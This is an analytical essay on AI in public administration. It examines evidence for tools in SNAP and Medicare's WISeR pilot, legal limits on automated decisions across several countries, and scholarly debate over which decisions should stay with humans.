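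The evidence for the AI tools is thin. Michigan uses one called MiCARA to look for mistakes before caseworkers approve a case. A state official told legislators in March 2026 that it had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that these reviews identified $150,000 in potential errors, less than $9 per case. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) links the same sum to about 1,500 reviews, or $100 per case. Neither figure shows how many of the potential errors were real, or how many of them staff would have caught without the tool. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has requested records that would show whether the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language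 isn't English.

Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that gives each case a risk score. SAS says the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months, and the state says it has not caused any wrongful denials or delays. If caseworkers would not have found any of that money otherwise, and the monthly amount holds steady, the overpayments found will exceed the system's cost within a year. But nobody has published a comparison with what caseworkers would have found by choosing cases another way. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for similar technology, which seven members of Congress called "relatively unproven".

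West Virginia has paid nearly $900,000 for the same SAS technology as Nevada and expects it to be fully operational in early 2027. The state could still have caseworkers review a random sample of cases alongside the ones the system selects. Because both states use the same product, a good trial in one would also be useful to the other, and sharing a trial would cost each state less than running its own.

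### Medicare's WISeR model

The buyer in the food-stamp programme has a financial reason to adopt a tool too soon, and in Medicare the vendor also has a financial reason to refuse people.

Medicare is the US health insurance programme for people who are disabled or at least 65. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service and rarely requires them to get approval first, which gives them a reason to provide too much care. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites figures from the health research organisation KFF on skin substitutes, which cover wounds. Average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

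In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), a six-year pilot in six states. It covers 13 kinds of treatment, including skin substitutes and spinal injections for pain. Doctors who want to be sure Medicare will pay must ask first. Six private companies assess the requests with the help of AI, and a clinician must review every denial.

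CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. The digital rights group EFF puts that share at up to 20 percent, while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts it at up to 25 percent. The HEALTH CARE un-covered article also reports that CMS's own actuary warned that this gave the companies "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

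The pilot has two financial safeguards. A company loses its payment for a denial if the patient wins on appeal, as Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, and it earns less if its decisions are late or inaccurate. But according to records EFF obtained by suing CMS, poor quality scores reduce pay by only 5 to 10 percent. Suppose a company denied 20 percent more requests of the same average value and lost 10 percent of its pay for poor quality. It would still earn 8 percent more, as long as none of the extra denials were overturned.

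CMS also launched the pilot before the technology was ready. About a month beforehand, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, said it had not fully tested its software and would approve every request until the software was finished. CMS did not postpone the launch. The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. In the first three months, two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests, and one of them denied more than it approved. These counts do not measure how many of the denials were wrong.

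CMS planned to evaluate the programme. It chose the six states partly because it could compare them with others, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026). Within three months, it also sent letters to four of the six companies challenging their performance, but the public saw them only in October, after EFF sued. In May, when patients had already been subject to the programme for months, the Government Accountability Office found that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before starting it, as Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*.

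The best evidence so far comes from health researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal injections fell by 15 percent relative to other states, and the other services requiring approval by 19.5 percent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that use of services that needed no approval did not change significantly. The new requirement therefore probably caused the fall.

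That is good evidence that WISeR reduces treatment, but its stated aim is to reduce wasteful treatment. Neprash says they cannot yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The savings estimate also leaves out the burden on patients. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection.

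The comparison also can't show whether AI contributed anything, because it compares states that require approval with states that don't. Requiring approval from human reviewers might have reduced treatment just as much. To find out, CMS could randomly assign requests to clinicians working with or without the AI. Doctors with no stake in the savings could then check a sample of approvals and denials without knowing which requests had been approved, and CMS could track what happened to the patients. CMS would need those results before extending WISeR to cancer treatment or air ambulances, which a June 2025 planning document lists as possible additions.

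## Which decisions does the law allow a machine to make?

A court could annul a language model's decisions on unemployment claims even if the state had shown in a careful trial that the model decides them better than its officials do. Judges ask whether the agency had the power to decide in this way and whether it treated the claimant fairly, and showing that the model is accurate does not settle either question.

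### The duties that automation strains

Most legal systems expect a public decision-maker to have authority. Statutes usually give the power to decide to a minister, a commissioner or an authorised officer, and a court may find that software is none of these. If the law leaves the official any discretion, the official must use it. In Britain and Australia, an agency acts unlawfully if it applies a fixed policy, even a sensible one, to every case without considering exceptions, as it would by leaving these decisions to a program that cannot make any.

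Other duties protect the claimant more directly. An agency usually has to hear people before it decides against them, give reasons they can use in an appeal, and keep enough of a record for a court or tribunal to review the decision. Australia's job-seeker software breached the duty to exercise discretion and Michigan's MiDAS breached the duty to hear people first, and more capable programs could have done the same.

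### Germany: a statute and no discretion

Germany has the clearest rule. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a binding decision entirely by machine if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment" (Guckelberger, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, 2024). An authority has such a margin when courts largely accept its judgement on whether someone meets a vague standard, as with an exam mark. Most of the federal states have adopted the same rule.

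Tax and social security have their own, looser rules, which let the authority fully automate a decision unless something about the case calls for an official. Taxpayers can bring in an official by writing in a free-text box on the return. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) compares the official's new role to that of a "process manager", who concentrates on unusual cases and on tasks that need judgement and empathy.

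A lawyer can apply section 35a before anyone builds a system, and the answer changes when the law does. In the Australian job-seeker case, an official would only have had to notice that "must cancel" had become "may cancel". But a decision without discretion can still be hard. In law, there is only one right answer to whether a worker had good cause to quit, but someone has to weigh two conflicting accounts to find it. As worded, section 35a would let a statute assign that question to a language model.

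Austria may follow. A 2026 proposal published by its Parliament would allow fully automated written decisions in general administrative procedure and let people apply through a chatbot.

### Article 22 and the score that decides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Agencies mostly need the third exception, so a statute like Germany's or Estonia's both permits automation under national law and, if it provides safeguards, meets the GDPR's requirement.

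In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the computer proposes. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan after a negative report asked the company how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms, withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and pointed out that its customers made the decisions.

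The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a low score. The CJEU held that calculating the score was an automated decision because the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the refusal, and the bank could not have explained it properly because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains.

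For governments, this means that calling a score "advice" is not enough. If caseworkers nearly always follow a supplier's fraud score, producing the score probably needs a statute with safeguards. The court set no figure for how often counts as "strongly", so it is unclear whether the caseworkers in the food-stamp experiment, who reported following about 70 percent of the chatbot's suggestions, would meet the test. Part of the reasoning also depends on a separate company holding the information, so it applies less directly to an agency that calculates its own scores. The Austrian court that lifted the ban on scoring job seekers emphasised that advisers had the authority to override the score, but SCHUFA suggests that how often they do so in practice also matters.

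### What counts as an explanation

In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit too weak. The firm that made the assessment told her it had given certain personal data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information it gave her even suggested her credit was good.

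The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient, because she could not be expected to understand either. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A benefits agency, for example, could write, "You have 11 months of insurance, and with 12 we would have paid you." If an organisation believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must go to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports.

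The court reasoned that people need this right because they have to understand a decision before they can usefully contest it, and it did not accept a system's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain. But the ruling concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so a claimant whose caseworker genuinely weighed a score against other evidence may be owed less of an explanation. The EU AI Act partly fills this gap with a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on high-risk systems, whether or not a human was involved.

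### Britain loosens the rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. The old version barred organisations from making significant decisions by machine alone unless an exception applied. The new one generally allows such decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, so they affect decisions about disability benefits.

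The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which should stop agencies from relying on an official who approves everything. The larger change is that the main protection now often starts when the person objects, whereas an agency once had to find legal authority for the automation itself before starting. Many people will never object, just as most people sued over debts in Los Angeles never respond.

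### Australia: a letter that was not a decision

Australia has no general equivalent of section 35a or Article 22. In 2014 a tax official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter offering to settle a taxpayer's debt for a lump sum of about A$839,000, which the letter said included interest. The taxpayer, named Pintarich, paid it. The tax office later demanded several hundred thousand dollars more in interest, saying nobody had agreed to waive it.

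In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and the official had never considered waiving the interest. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, argued that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation.

Under the majority's reasoning, citizens cannot rely on a favourable letter if no official gave it any thought. If an unfavourable letter is not a decision either, it is unclear what they can ask a court to review. Parliament has avoided the problem in some areas by statute. Social security law, for example, treats a computer's decision as if the head of the department had made it. That provision gives the authority to decide, but it did not make the job-seeker cancellations lawful.

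In 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs.

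### The South African grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to working-age adults with little or no income. People can normally apply only online. Software checks each applicant against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checks how much money went into the applicant's bank account that month, and refuses anyone who received more than R624. Under the 2022 regulations, the bank check prevailed if it disagreed with the database checks.

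The bank check counts deposits regardless of their purpose. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral. The money goes to the undertaker, but the software counts it as income. An appeal could not correct this, because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence.

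Two campaigning organisations sued, and in January 2025 they won most of what they asked for in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Judge Twala of the Gauteng High Court held that "income" meant money received regularly from work, business or investments, so the bank check measured the wrong thing. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The judge also concluded that the government was using the checks to save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

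The Treasury argued that no other method could test the means of so many people as reliably, and that without the bank check the grant would go to people who did not need it. The judge agreed that a scheme of this size needs protection against fraud, but held that the state may not design that protection to exclude people entitled to the money. The campaigners had suggested that the state ignore the bank check's results until it had fixed the faults. The Gauteng High Court went further and struck down the provisions for both the bank and database checks. It also ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices and new evidence on appeal.

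The scale of the error is uncertain. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners' lawyer told the appeal hearing that the databases might wrongly exclude as many as 33 percent of applicants. In 2020 the agency rejected 2.1 million people because they appeared in the unemployment insurance database, and it later said that up to 85 percent of those rejections might have been wrong, according to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*. The lawyer also said that 99 percent of appeals fail. An appeal that relies on the same data will repeat most of the same mistakes, so this failure rate does not show that the original refusals were right.

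The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. The department's lawyer argued that the online system reaches 15 million people a month, which staff could never do, and that payments would stop if the department had to redesign the checks. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury put the cost of expanding the grant as ordered at up to R139 billion a year, and that the judges asked whether the online system excluded people without phones. The court reserved judgment, and the government is holding back its plan for a permanent income support scheme until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

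Even if the High Court's ruling survives, it does not ban automation, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), where he also calls for close monitoring. A system would avoid the judge's most serious objections if it could tell a wage from a funeral collection and if appeals allowed evidence.

### An undisclosed formula in Idaho

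The United States has no general law on automated decisions either, but its Constitution requires "due process", meaning fair procedure, before a government takes away a benefit someone is entitled to. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over the formula it used to set their care budgets. Many had seen their budgets fall without learning why, and the state at first refused to reveal the formula, which it considered a trade secret.

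When the claimants' lawyers obtained the formula, they found that the state had discarded much of the data as unusable and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 a federal court held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process, and that the state's notices did not give people enough information to challenge a cut. Idaho agreed to develop a new method. The formula used ordinary statistics, so the state could have explained it from the start.

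The main limits in these legal systems compare as follows:

| Legal system | When a machine may decide |
|---|---|
| Germany | When a legal provision permits it and there is no discretion or margin of assessment. In tax and social security, when nothing calls for an official |
| EU data protection law | When a contract, explicit consent or a law with safeguards allows it. The limit also covers scores on which others rely heavily |
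| Britain | Generally, if people can contest the decision and get human intervention, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| Australia | When the statute for that programme provides for it |
| South Africa | Within statutory limits on purely automated decisions, and if the method is reasonable and fair under the constitution |
| United States | No general ban, but due process requires a reliable method and notices that people can use to challenge the result |

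### Does US law need to change?

The court decided *K.W.* on principles far older than the software. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) argues that such principles can accommodate even a government that runs largely on machine learning. US law has never required complete transparency. An agency that fines a company for storing food too warm must show that its thermometer is accurate, but not how the thermometer works. Coglianese thinks an agency could similarly justify a model by describing its type, purpose and data, and by showing that it meets its purpose at least as well as the existing process.

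Courts also tend to defer to agencies on technical matters. Under the Supreme Court's test for due process, courts weigh the person's interest, the chance of reducing errors, and the cost to the government, so an accurate and inexpensive system should do well. Coglianese adds that the present system is not very fair. Among the 15 busiest judges in one Social Security office, approval rates for claims ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent.

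Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, replies that the law protects more than accuracy. People should be judged individually by criteria announced in advance, rules should have an understandable connection to their purpose, and outsiders should be able to review decisions. Suppose a model shows that truck drivers with certain credit scores, certain genes and a family history of alcohol abuse have more accidents. Bell expects courts to reject a licensing rule based on this pattern unless the agency can explain the connection. The rule would penalise people for their relatives, and drivers who wanted a licence would try to raise their credit scores instead of driving better.

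Bell also relies on *Allentown Mack*, a 1998 case in which the Supreme Court held that a labour board could not lawfully announce one standard of proof and demand a higher one in practice, even if it did so consistently. Bell argues that a machine learning model likewise creates and applies its own hidden standard. A pattern is also poor evidence of a particular past event. If someone's computer screen is blue 90 percent of the time, blue is a good guess for tomorrow, but to find out whether it was blue at 9:33 last night, it is better to ask the person who was looking at it.

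The thermometer comparison works when a model measures the fact the legal decision depends on, such as the number of months on a scanned insurance record. It works badly for the truck drivers, because the decision depends on whether they are dangerous and the model measures other things. Drivers also have no independent way to measure their own risk, as a food company does when it brings in a second thermometer.

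But Bell's appeal to individual judgement would also count against ordinary rules, which don't judge people individually either. Bell's own example is a 1960 rule that grounded airline pilots at 60 because heart attacks become more common with age, although many older pilots were healthier than younger ones. A model that used medical records would ground fewer pilots unnecessarily. The age rule's advantage was that everyone could understand it and argue about it. Bell also accepts that models are good at prediction, which some decisions require, such as whether a disabled person could find work.

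### What better explanation could settle

Both articles predate the language models that agencies now use. A language model can quote the announced criteria and apply them to the facts of a claim, which seems to meet Bell's objection. But its stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, in which case the problem in *Allentown Mack* recurs and is harder to detect. An agency can test for this by running the same claim again with one fact changed. If the model's stated reason for refusing a worker is that they quit without good cause, but its answer changes when only the worker's postcode changes, then the postcode also affected the decision.

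Reliable explanations of this kind would settle much of the dispute about review. Claimants would know what to contest, officials would know when to override the system, and courts could see whether it had used a forbidden factor. Such explanations would also have ended the secrecy in *K.W.* But explaining a bad criterion does not justify using it. A truck driver who learns exactly how much a credit score counted can still object that it should not have counted at all.

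The South African bank check was easy to explain. The software added up an applicant's deposits and compared the total with R624. The check was unlawful because it treated deposits as income and because applicants could not correct that mistake on appeal.

Coglianese accepts that accurate decisions and good reasons may not be enough, since people also want someone to listen to them. The article therefore proposes replacing a right to a human decision with a right to human empathy, so that citizens would get the machine's accuracy and still be able to talk to an official. This could help someone who needs a refusal explained or a form filled in. It would not have helped the person with the funeral money unless the official could also accept the receipt and change the decision.

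## Are there decisions no machine should make, however capable it is?

A parliament can rewrite most legal limits on automated decisions, as Britain's did in 2025, so legislators need some other way to decide how far automation should go. Some scholars believe that people should make certain decisions even if a machine would decide better. Others reply that insisting on a worse decision-maker wrongs the people who are misjudged as a result.

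### The argument for a non-delegable core

In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. That objection would no longer hold if engineers built a wise enough machine. In *The Non-Delegable Core*, Engin and Hand (2025) argued instead that democratic legitimacy requires a "non-delegable core" of functions to stay under human authority, however capable machines become.

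Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, give the fullest version of the argument, which has roughly five steps:

1. A government's power over people is legitimate only if they can hold someone responsible for how it is used.
2. Holding someone responsible means being able to punish, remove or overrule them.
3. A software system cannot bear responsibility in this sense.
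4. For most decisions, it is enough that a responsible person stands behind the system. For some, that person must take part in the act of deciding.
5. Those are the decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance.

The third step depends on a distinction between being answerable and being accountable. A visa system is answerable when an auditor can read its logs, find out why it wrongly refused an applicant and measure how often it makes that mistake. Accountability also requires a person who bears the consequences, and a chain of authority that runs from that person through a minister and parliament to the voters. Engin and colleagues leave open whether humans judge better than machines.

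The fourth step is harder to defend. Ministers have always answered for thousands of decisions they never saw, so someone can be responsible for a decision without being directly involved in it. Engin and colleagues would reply that a person still made each of those decisions. They also hold that it isn't enough for an official to supervise the system or check its output afterwards.

Engin and colleagues apply a different test to harm that builds up over many decisions. A platform that removes one post rarely threatens anyone's fundamental rights, but millions of removals can narrow what citizens are able to read and discuss. For this kind of harm, they want an institution that monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it, rather than a human in every decision.

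### Why better systems could make the problem worse

Engin and Hand argue that this concern grows as systems improve, and call the problem the "accountability-capability paradox". An official who checks a system that is wrong in one case out of five will often find mistakes and has good reason to keep looking. If the system is wrong in one case out of 1,000, the official may go weeks without finding a mistake, and most of their disagreements with the system will be their own mistakes, so it becomes sensible to defer to it. But if the official always defers, the system is making the decisions, even though the agency never chose to delegate them.

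Engin and colleagues illustrate this with Robodebt, where the government gradually removed human review and it took a royal commission to establish who was accountable. Robodebt is a poor example because its calculation was crude and nobody deferred to it for its accuracy. The food-stamp experiment also fits the theory poorly, since caseworkers did not report deferring more to the better chatbots, but they could not tell which chatbots were better. The pressure to defer probably depends on officials knowing that a system has a good record, as they would after years of using it.

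If the paradox is real, the non-delegable core has a drawback that grows as machines improve. Officials must be free to overrule the system, and the better it is, the more often they will be wrong when they do. Engin and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that a state also fails the public by declining to use a capable system that would materially improve people's lives. Inside the core, however, they think accountability must take priority regardless of the drawbacks.

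### Three objections and their answers

One objection is that humans already make these decisions when they write the rules a system follows. Engin and colleagues answer that decisions in the core are those for which no rule written in advance is adequate. For example, if a law lets workers claim benefits when they had "good cause" to quit, the legislators cannot have decided the case of someone who quits for a reason they never imagined.

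Rules can't settle every case in advance, which is a good reason to keep machines from making decisions that need moral judgement. But that reason doesn't apply to every coercive decision. A fixed fine for speeding is coercive, yet a legislature can specify in advance exactly who must pay and how much. If the limits of rules are the reason to exclude machines, coercion alone should not put a decision off limits to them.

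Another proposal is to have a second AI system check the first. Engin and colleagues reply that this lengthens the chain of authority without putting a person at the end of it. They are right that a second system cannot supply accountability, but it may still prevent mistakes. An agency could use one for that purpose and make a named official responsible for both systems.

They consider the strongest objection to be that a well-designed system can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept all of this and want governments to have those benefits, but they argue that such improvements affect only what the system does and don't settle who is accountable for it. Someone with a valid claim might reasonably care more about being paid than about having an official to blame for a refusal.

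### The case from better outcomes

Suppose officials refuse benefits to 1,000 people, and 170 of those refusals are wrong. In a careful trial, an AI system makes only 50 wrong refusals in a comparable group. A law that reserves these decisions for officials would leave 120 more people without money they are entitled to. They may lose their homes or go hungry, and an official's readiness to take responsibility would not prevent that. On this view, the state needs to justify leaving the decisions to officials, just as it would need to justify using a machine that made 120 more mistakes.

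The legal scholar Aziz Huq looked for such a justification. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for a general right of this kind:

- Humans might be more accurate overall.
- People may have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons.
- A machine's decision may be too poorly reasoned or take too little account of the individual.
- Automation might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power.

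Huq finds that none of these interests justifies a general right to a human decision. One is the interest in taking part, but officials decide many claims on paper without meeting the claimant, and an automated system can be designed to accept evidence and explanations. If people need a chance to put their case, the law can require that chance without requiring a human to decide.

Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. The system would have to perform well and respect due process, privacy and equality. This would protect people from a bad system, but it would not guarantee any individual the correct result. In the example, an official might have paid some of the 50 people whom the system wrongly refused, and those people could fairly complain that a good average doesn't help them.

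The usual remedy is an appeal to a human, but Huq warns in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* that appeals can increase the number of mistakes. If the parents who challenge their children's low exam grades are mostly wealthy, for example, sympathetic reviewers may raise grades that were correct. Huq therefore wants reviews to examine a system's overall performance as well as individual cases. That would help future applicants, but someone who has just lost their income also needs a quick way to correct their own case.

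Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the idea that human failings justify handing decisions to machines. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Automated systems also tend to rely on whatever can be counted, which changes the decision itself. For instance, an office meant to assess whether a family is coping may end up counting the reports made about it. This problem is serious with risk scores but less so with language models, which can read a social worker's notes or a parent's letter, though they may still judge the family's circumstances badly.

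A human decision is not necessarily a humane one either. Under Coglianese's proposed right to human empathy, a machine could make decisions consistently while an official listened to the people affected. Consistency matters because a sympathetic hearing does little good if the result depends on which judge holds it.

Huq agrees with part of Engin and colleagues' non-delegable core. Huq would not use machines where there is no suitable measure for them to predict, or where a decision involves moral judgement. They disagree mainly about the rest of the list. Huq would let a machine make a coercive decision, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial, if the decision depended on a prediction that the machine made well.

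### Can the people who deploy a system answer for it?

Supporters of delegation can also accept that someone must be responsible and argue that it should be whoever put the system into use. A health minister who approves a vaccination programme answers for its results, although others give the injections. Similarly, a law could name the official who approves a benefits system, require that official to defend its error rate in public, and let parliament demand the official's removal if the system fails.

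Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests legal tools that could support this in the United States. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would need a new legal procedure. Courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited the system properly. An official who had approved a system without adequate testing would then find it hard to blame the vendor.

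Engin and colleagues doubt that anyone would be held responsible for a machine's decision. They expect designers, buyers, users and overseers to blame one another, and the facial recognition arrest in Detroit showed that this fear is realistic. But putting a human in every decision does not solve the problem. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials made the decisions, and it still took years for anyone senior to answer for them.

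If a citizen asks why an agency uses an AI system, the official who approved it can produce the trial results. If the citizen asks, "Why did you do this to me?", the official can cite the rule and the facts, provided the system applied a fixed rule. But if the system made a moral judgement about that person's life, the official can say only that it usually judges well. This inability to explain the particular judgement is the best reason to want a human in the decision, but it arises in far from all decisions that involve rights or coercion.

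### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make a different argument for human judgement in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. In a democracy, they argue, the person who judges and the person judged should be able to change places. Jurors in a criminal trial know that they could one day be defendants, which makes a verdict part of how citizens govern themselves rather than something an outside power does to them. A machine will never stand trial, so on this view it should not sit on a jury.

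Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, say that role reversal, the possibility that a judge could one day be the person judged, gives us a reason to keep some human judgement even if machines become better in every practical respect. They also argue that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. An agency could program a system to waive fines for people in hardship, but that would arguably just be a more lenient rule. A language model might respond to a plea that no rule had anticipated. Its decision could be identical to a merciful judge's, so if it still isn't mercy, the reason must be that the machine could never need mercy itself.

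The role-reversal argument fits juries well because jurors are drawn from the public, but many officials could never change places with the people they judge. An immigration officer who is a citizen will not face deportation, and a well-paid judge is unlikely to apply for food stamps. Either these officials' decisions are already flawed, or role reversal is valuable but not essential. If it is valuable because it makes judges careful and fair, a machine that was careful and fair for other reasons might do just as well. To rule out the machine, we have to value role reversal for its own sake and accept some worse verdicts to preserve it.

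### Three types of administrative decision

Caputo takes a middle position. Instead of asking whether AI should make government decisions in general, Caputo sorts the work of agencies into three types:

| Type | Examples | What AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| High-volume decisions with little discretion | Benefit claims, licences, permits | Match facts to criteria, flag unusual cases and explain results |
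| Technical rules based on complex evidence | Air quality standards, drug approvals | Make the evidence easier to produce and check, without replacing experts' judgement |
| Choices between competing values | Cutting emissions or protecting production, privacy or security | Show what the choice involves, but not make it |

When AI is used to choose between values, the danger is that a political choice passes for a neutral calculation, which Caputo calls "values laundering". For example, a model might calculate that a pollution rule's benefits exceed its costs. That result depends on the monetary value the model assigns to saving a life and how much it discounts harm to future generations. AI can show legislators how the result changes under other assumptions, and who gains and loses in each case, but it has no democratic authority to choose the assumptions.

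Caputo disagrees with Engin and colleagues about welfare decisions. Caputo looks at how much judgement a decision requires, and puts disability claims in the group where AI can help most, because officials apply criteria set out in law. Caputo even considers having one or a few systems decide most cases. Engin and colleagues look at what a decision can do to a person, and give a welfare decision as an example of one that no machine may make.

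Caputo's approach makes better use of what machines do well, but some decisions don't fit neatly into its categories. Disability criteria leave enough room for judgement that officials often disagree. Even a simple benefits system involves a value choice, because it must balance wrongful refusals against wrongful payments. If programmers set that balance without telling anyone, they have presented a value choice as a technical one, which is what Caputo fears. Parliament or a minister could instead set the balance publicly and let the system handle the claims.

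### A parking fine

Suppose a city's cameras read number plates, check which drivers have paid to park and send fines without an official seeing them. Most people would accept this if the cameras were accurate and mistakes were easy to correct. Both the view that outcomes matter most and Caputo's scheme support it.

The non-delegable core is hard to apply to this case. A fine is an exercise of coercive power, so a literal reading of the list would require a human to decide every one. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field to later work, and they could exclude small fines by requiring a serious degree of coercion. But the category would then depend on how much harm a decision does and how easily the state can put it right (the city can refund a wrongful fine with interest), and both are matters of degree.

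Role reversal adds little here. A traffic warden who drives could get a parking ticket too, but it is hard to see what drivers lose when a camera replaces the warden. Mercy matters more, because a driver who stopped when a passenger was having a heart attack should be able to reach someone with the power to cancel the fine, even if the rules list no such exception. That requires a human only for the unusual cases.

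Engin and colleagues' concern about patterns across many decisions is more useful than their list. If the city put most of its cameras in poor districts, the scheme could be unfair even if every fine were correct. Drivers could not show this by appealing one ticket at a time, so the city would need someone to examine where fines are issued and move the cameras.

### The removal of a child

A state decision to take a child from its parents meets every condition on Engin and colleagues' list. It interferes with a fundamental right, is carried out by force if the parents resist, and takes away years together that cannot be restored. It also requires someone to weigh the danger at home against the harm of separation.

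An agency can limit the harm from automated visa decisions by letting a machine approve applications but not refuse them. Neither answer is safe when the decision is whether to remove a child at risk from home, because a wrong removal breaks up a family and wrongly leaving the child there can be fatal.

This also makes the argument from better outcomes more pressing than it is for parking. Suppose a system could reduce both serious injuries and needless separations. Anyone who would still forbid it to decide has to be willing to defend that choice to a child who was injured because a judge overruled a correct warning, and who is not helped by the judge's accountability.

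No such system has been shown to exist, and it would be hard to prove that one did. The Colorado child-protection trial concerned only which reports to investigate, and social workers made that decision. A model could learn to estimate the chance that a child will be badly hurt at home, but no record of past cases can establish whether a 5 percent chance is high enough to justify removal. A model trained on past court orders would learn only what earlier judges thought. Before researchers could count the model's mistakes, they would have to decide how many needless separations to accept in order to prevent one serious injury.

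This suggests dividing the work between a system and a judge. The system can estimate the danger, if tests show that it does so better than people. The judge hears the parents, weighs the danger against the harm of separation and gives reasons for the order. Huq's limit on moral judgements and Caputo's limit on choices between values support the same division. Having considered the family, the judge could also explain the decision to the parents, which the official who bought the system could not do.

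The judge may still come to follow the estimate automatically, as the paradox predicts. Requiring the judge to give reasons for either ordering or refusing removal would make this harder, but a judge could still write a paragraph to justify whichever decision fits the estimate. If parents, judges and the public all found that a future system weighed these harms better than judges do, Huq's objection would weaken. Engin and colleagues' objection and the case for role reversal would remain, because neither depends on the machine being worse.

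### What the public thinks

One might expect citizens to settle this question themselves, since it is their government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people in Britain react to delegating government work to AI. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare and bail. Each description showed, at random, officials doing the work, AI doing it with practical benefits, or AI doing it with the same benefits and a warning. The three warnings were that the government would become dependent on AI and lose human skills, that people could not fully contest the AI's decisions, and that the AI's workings were hard to see into.

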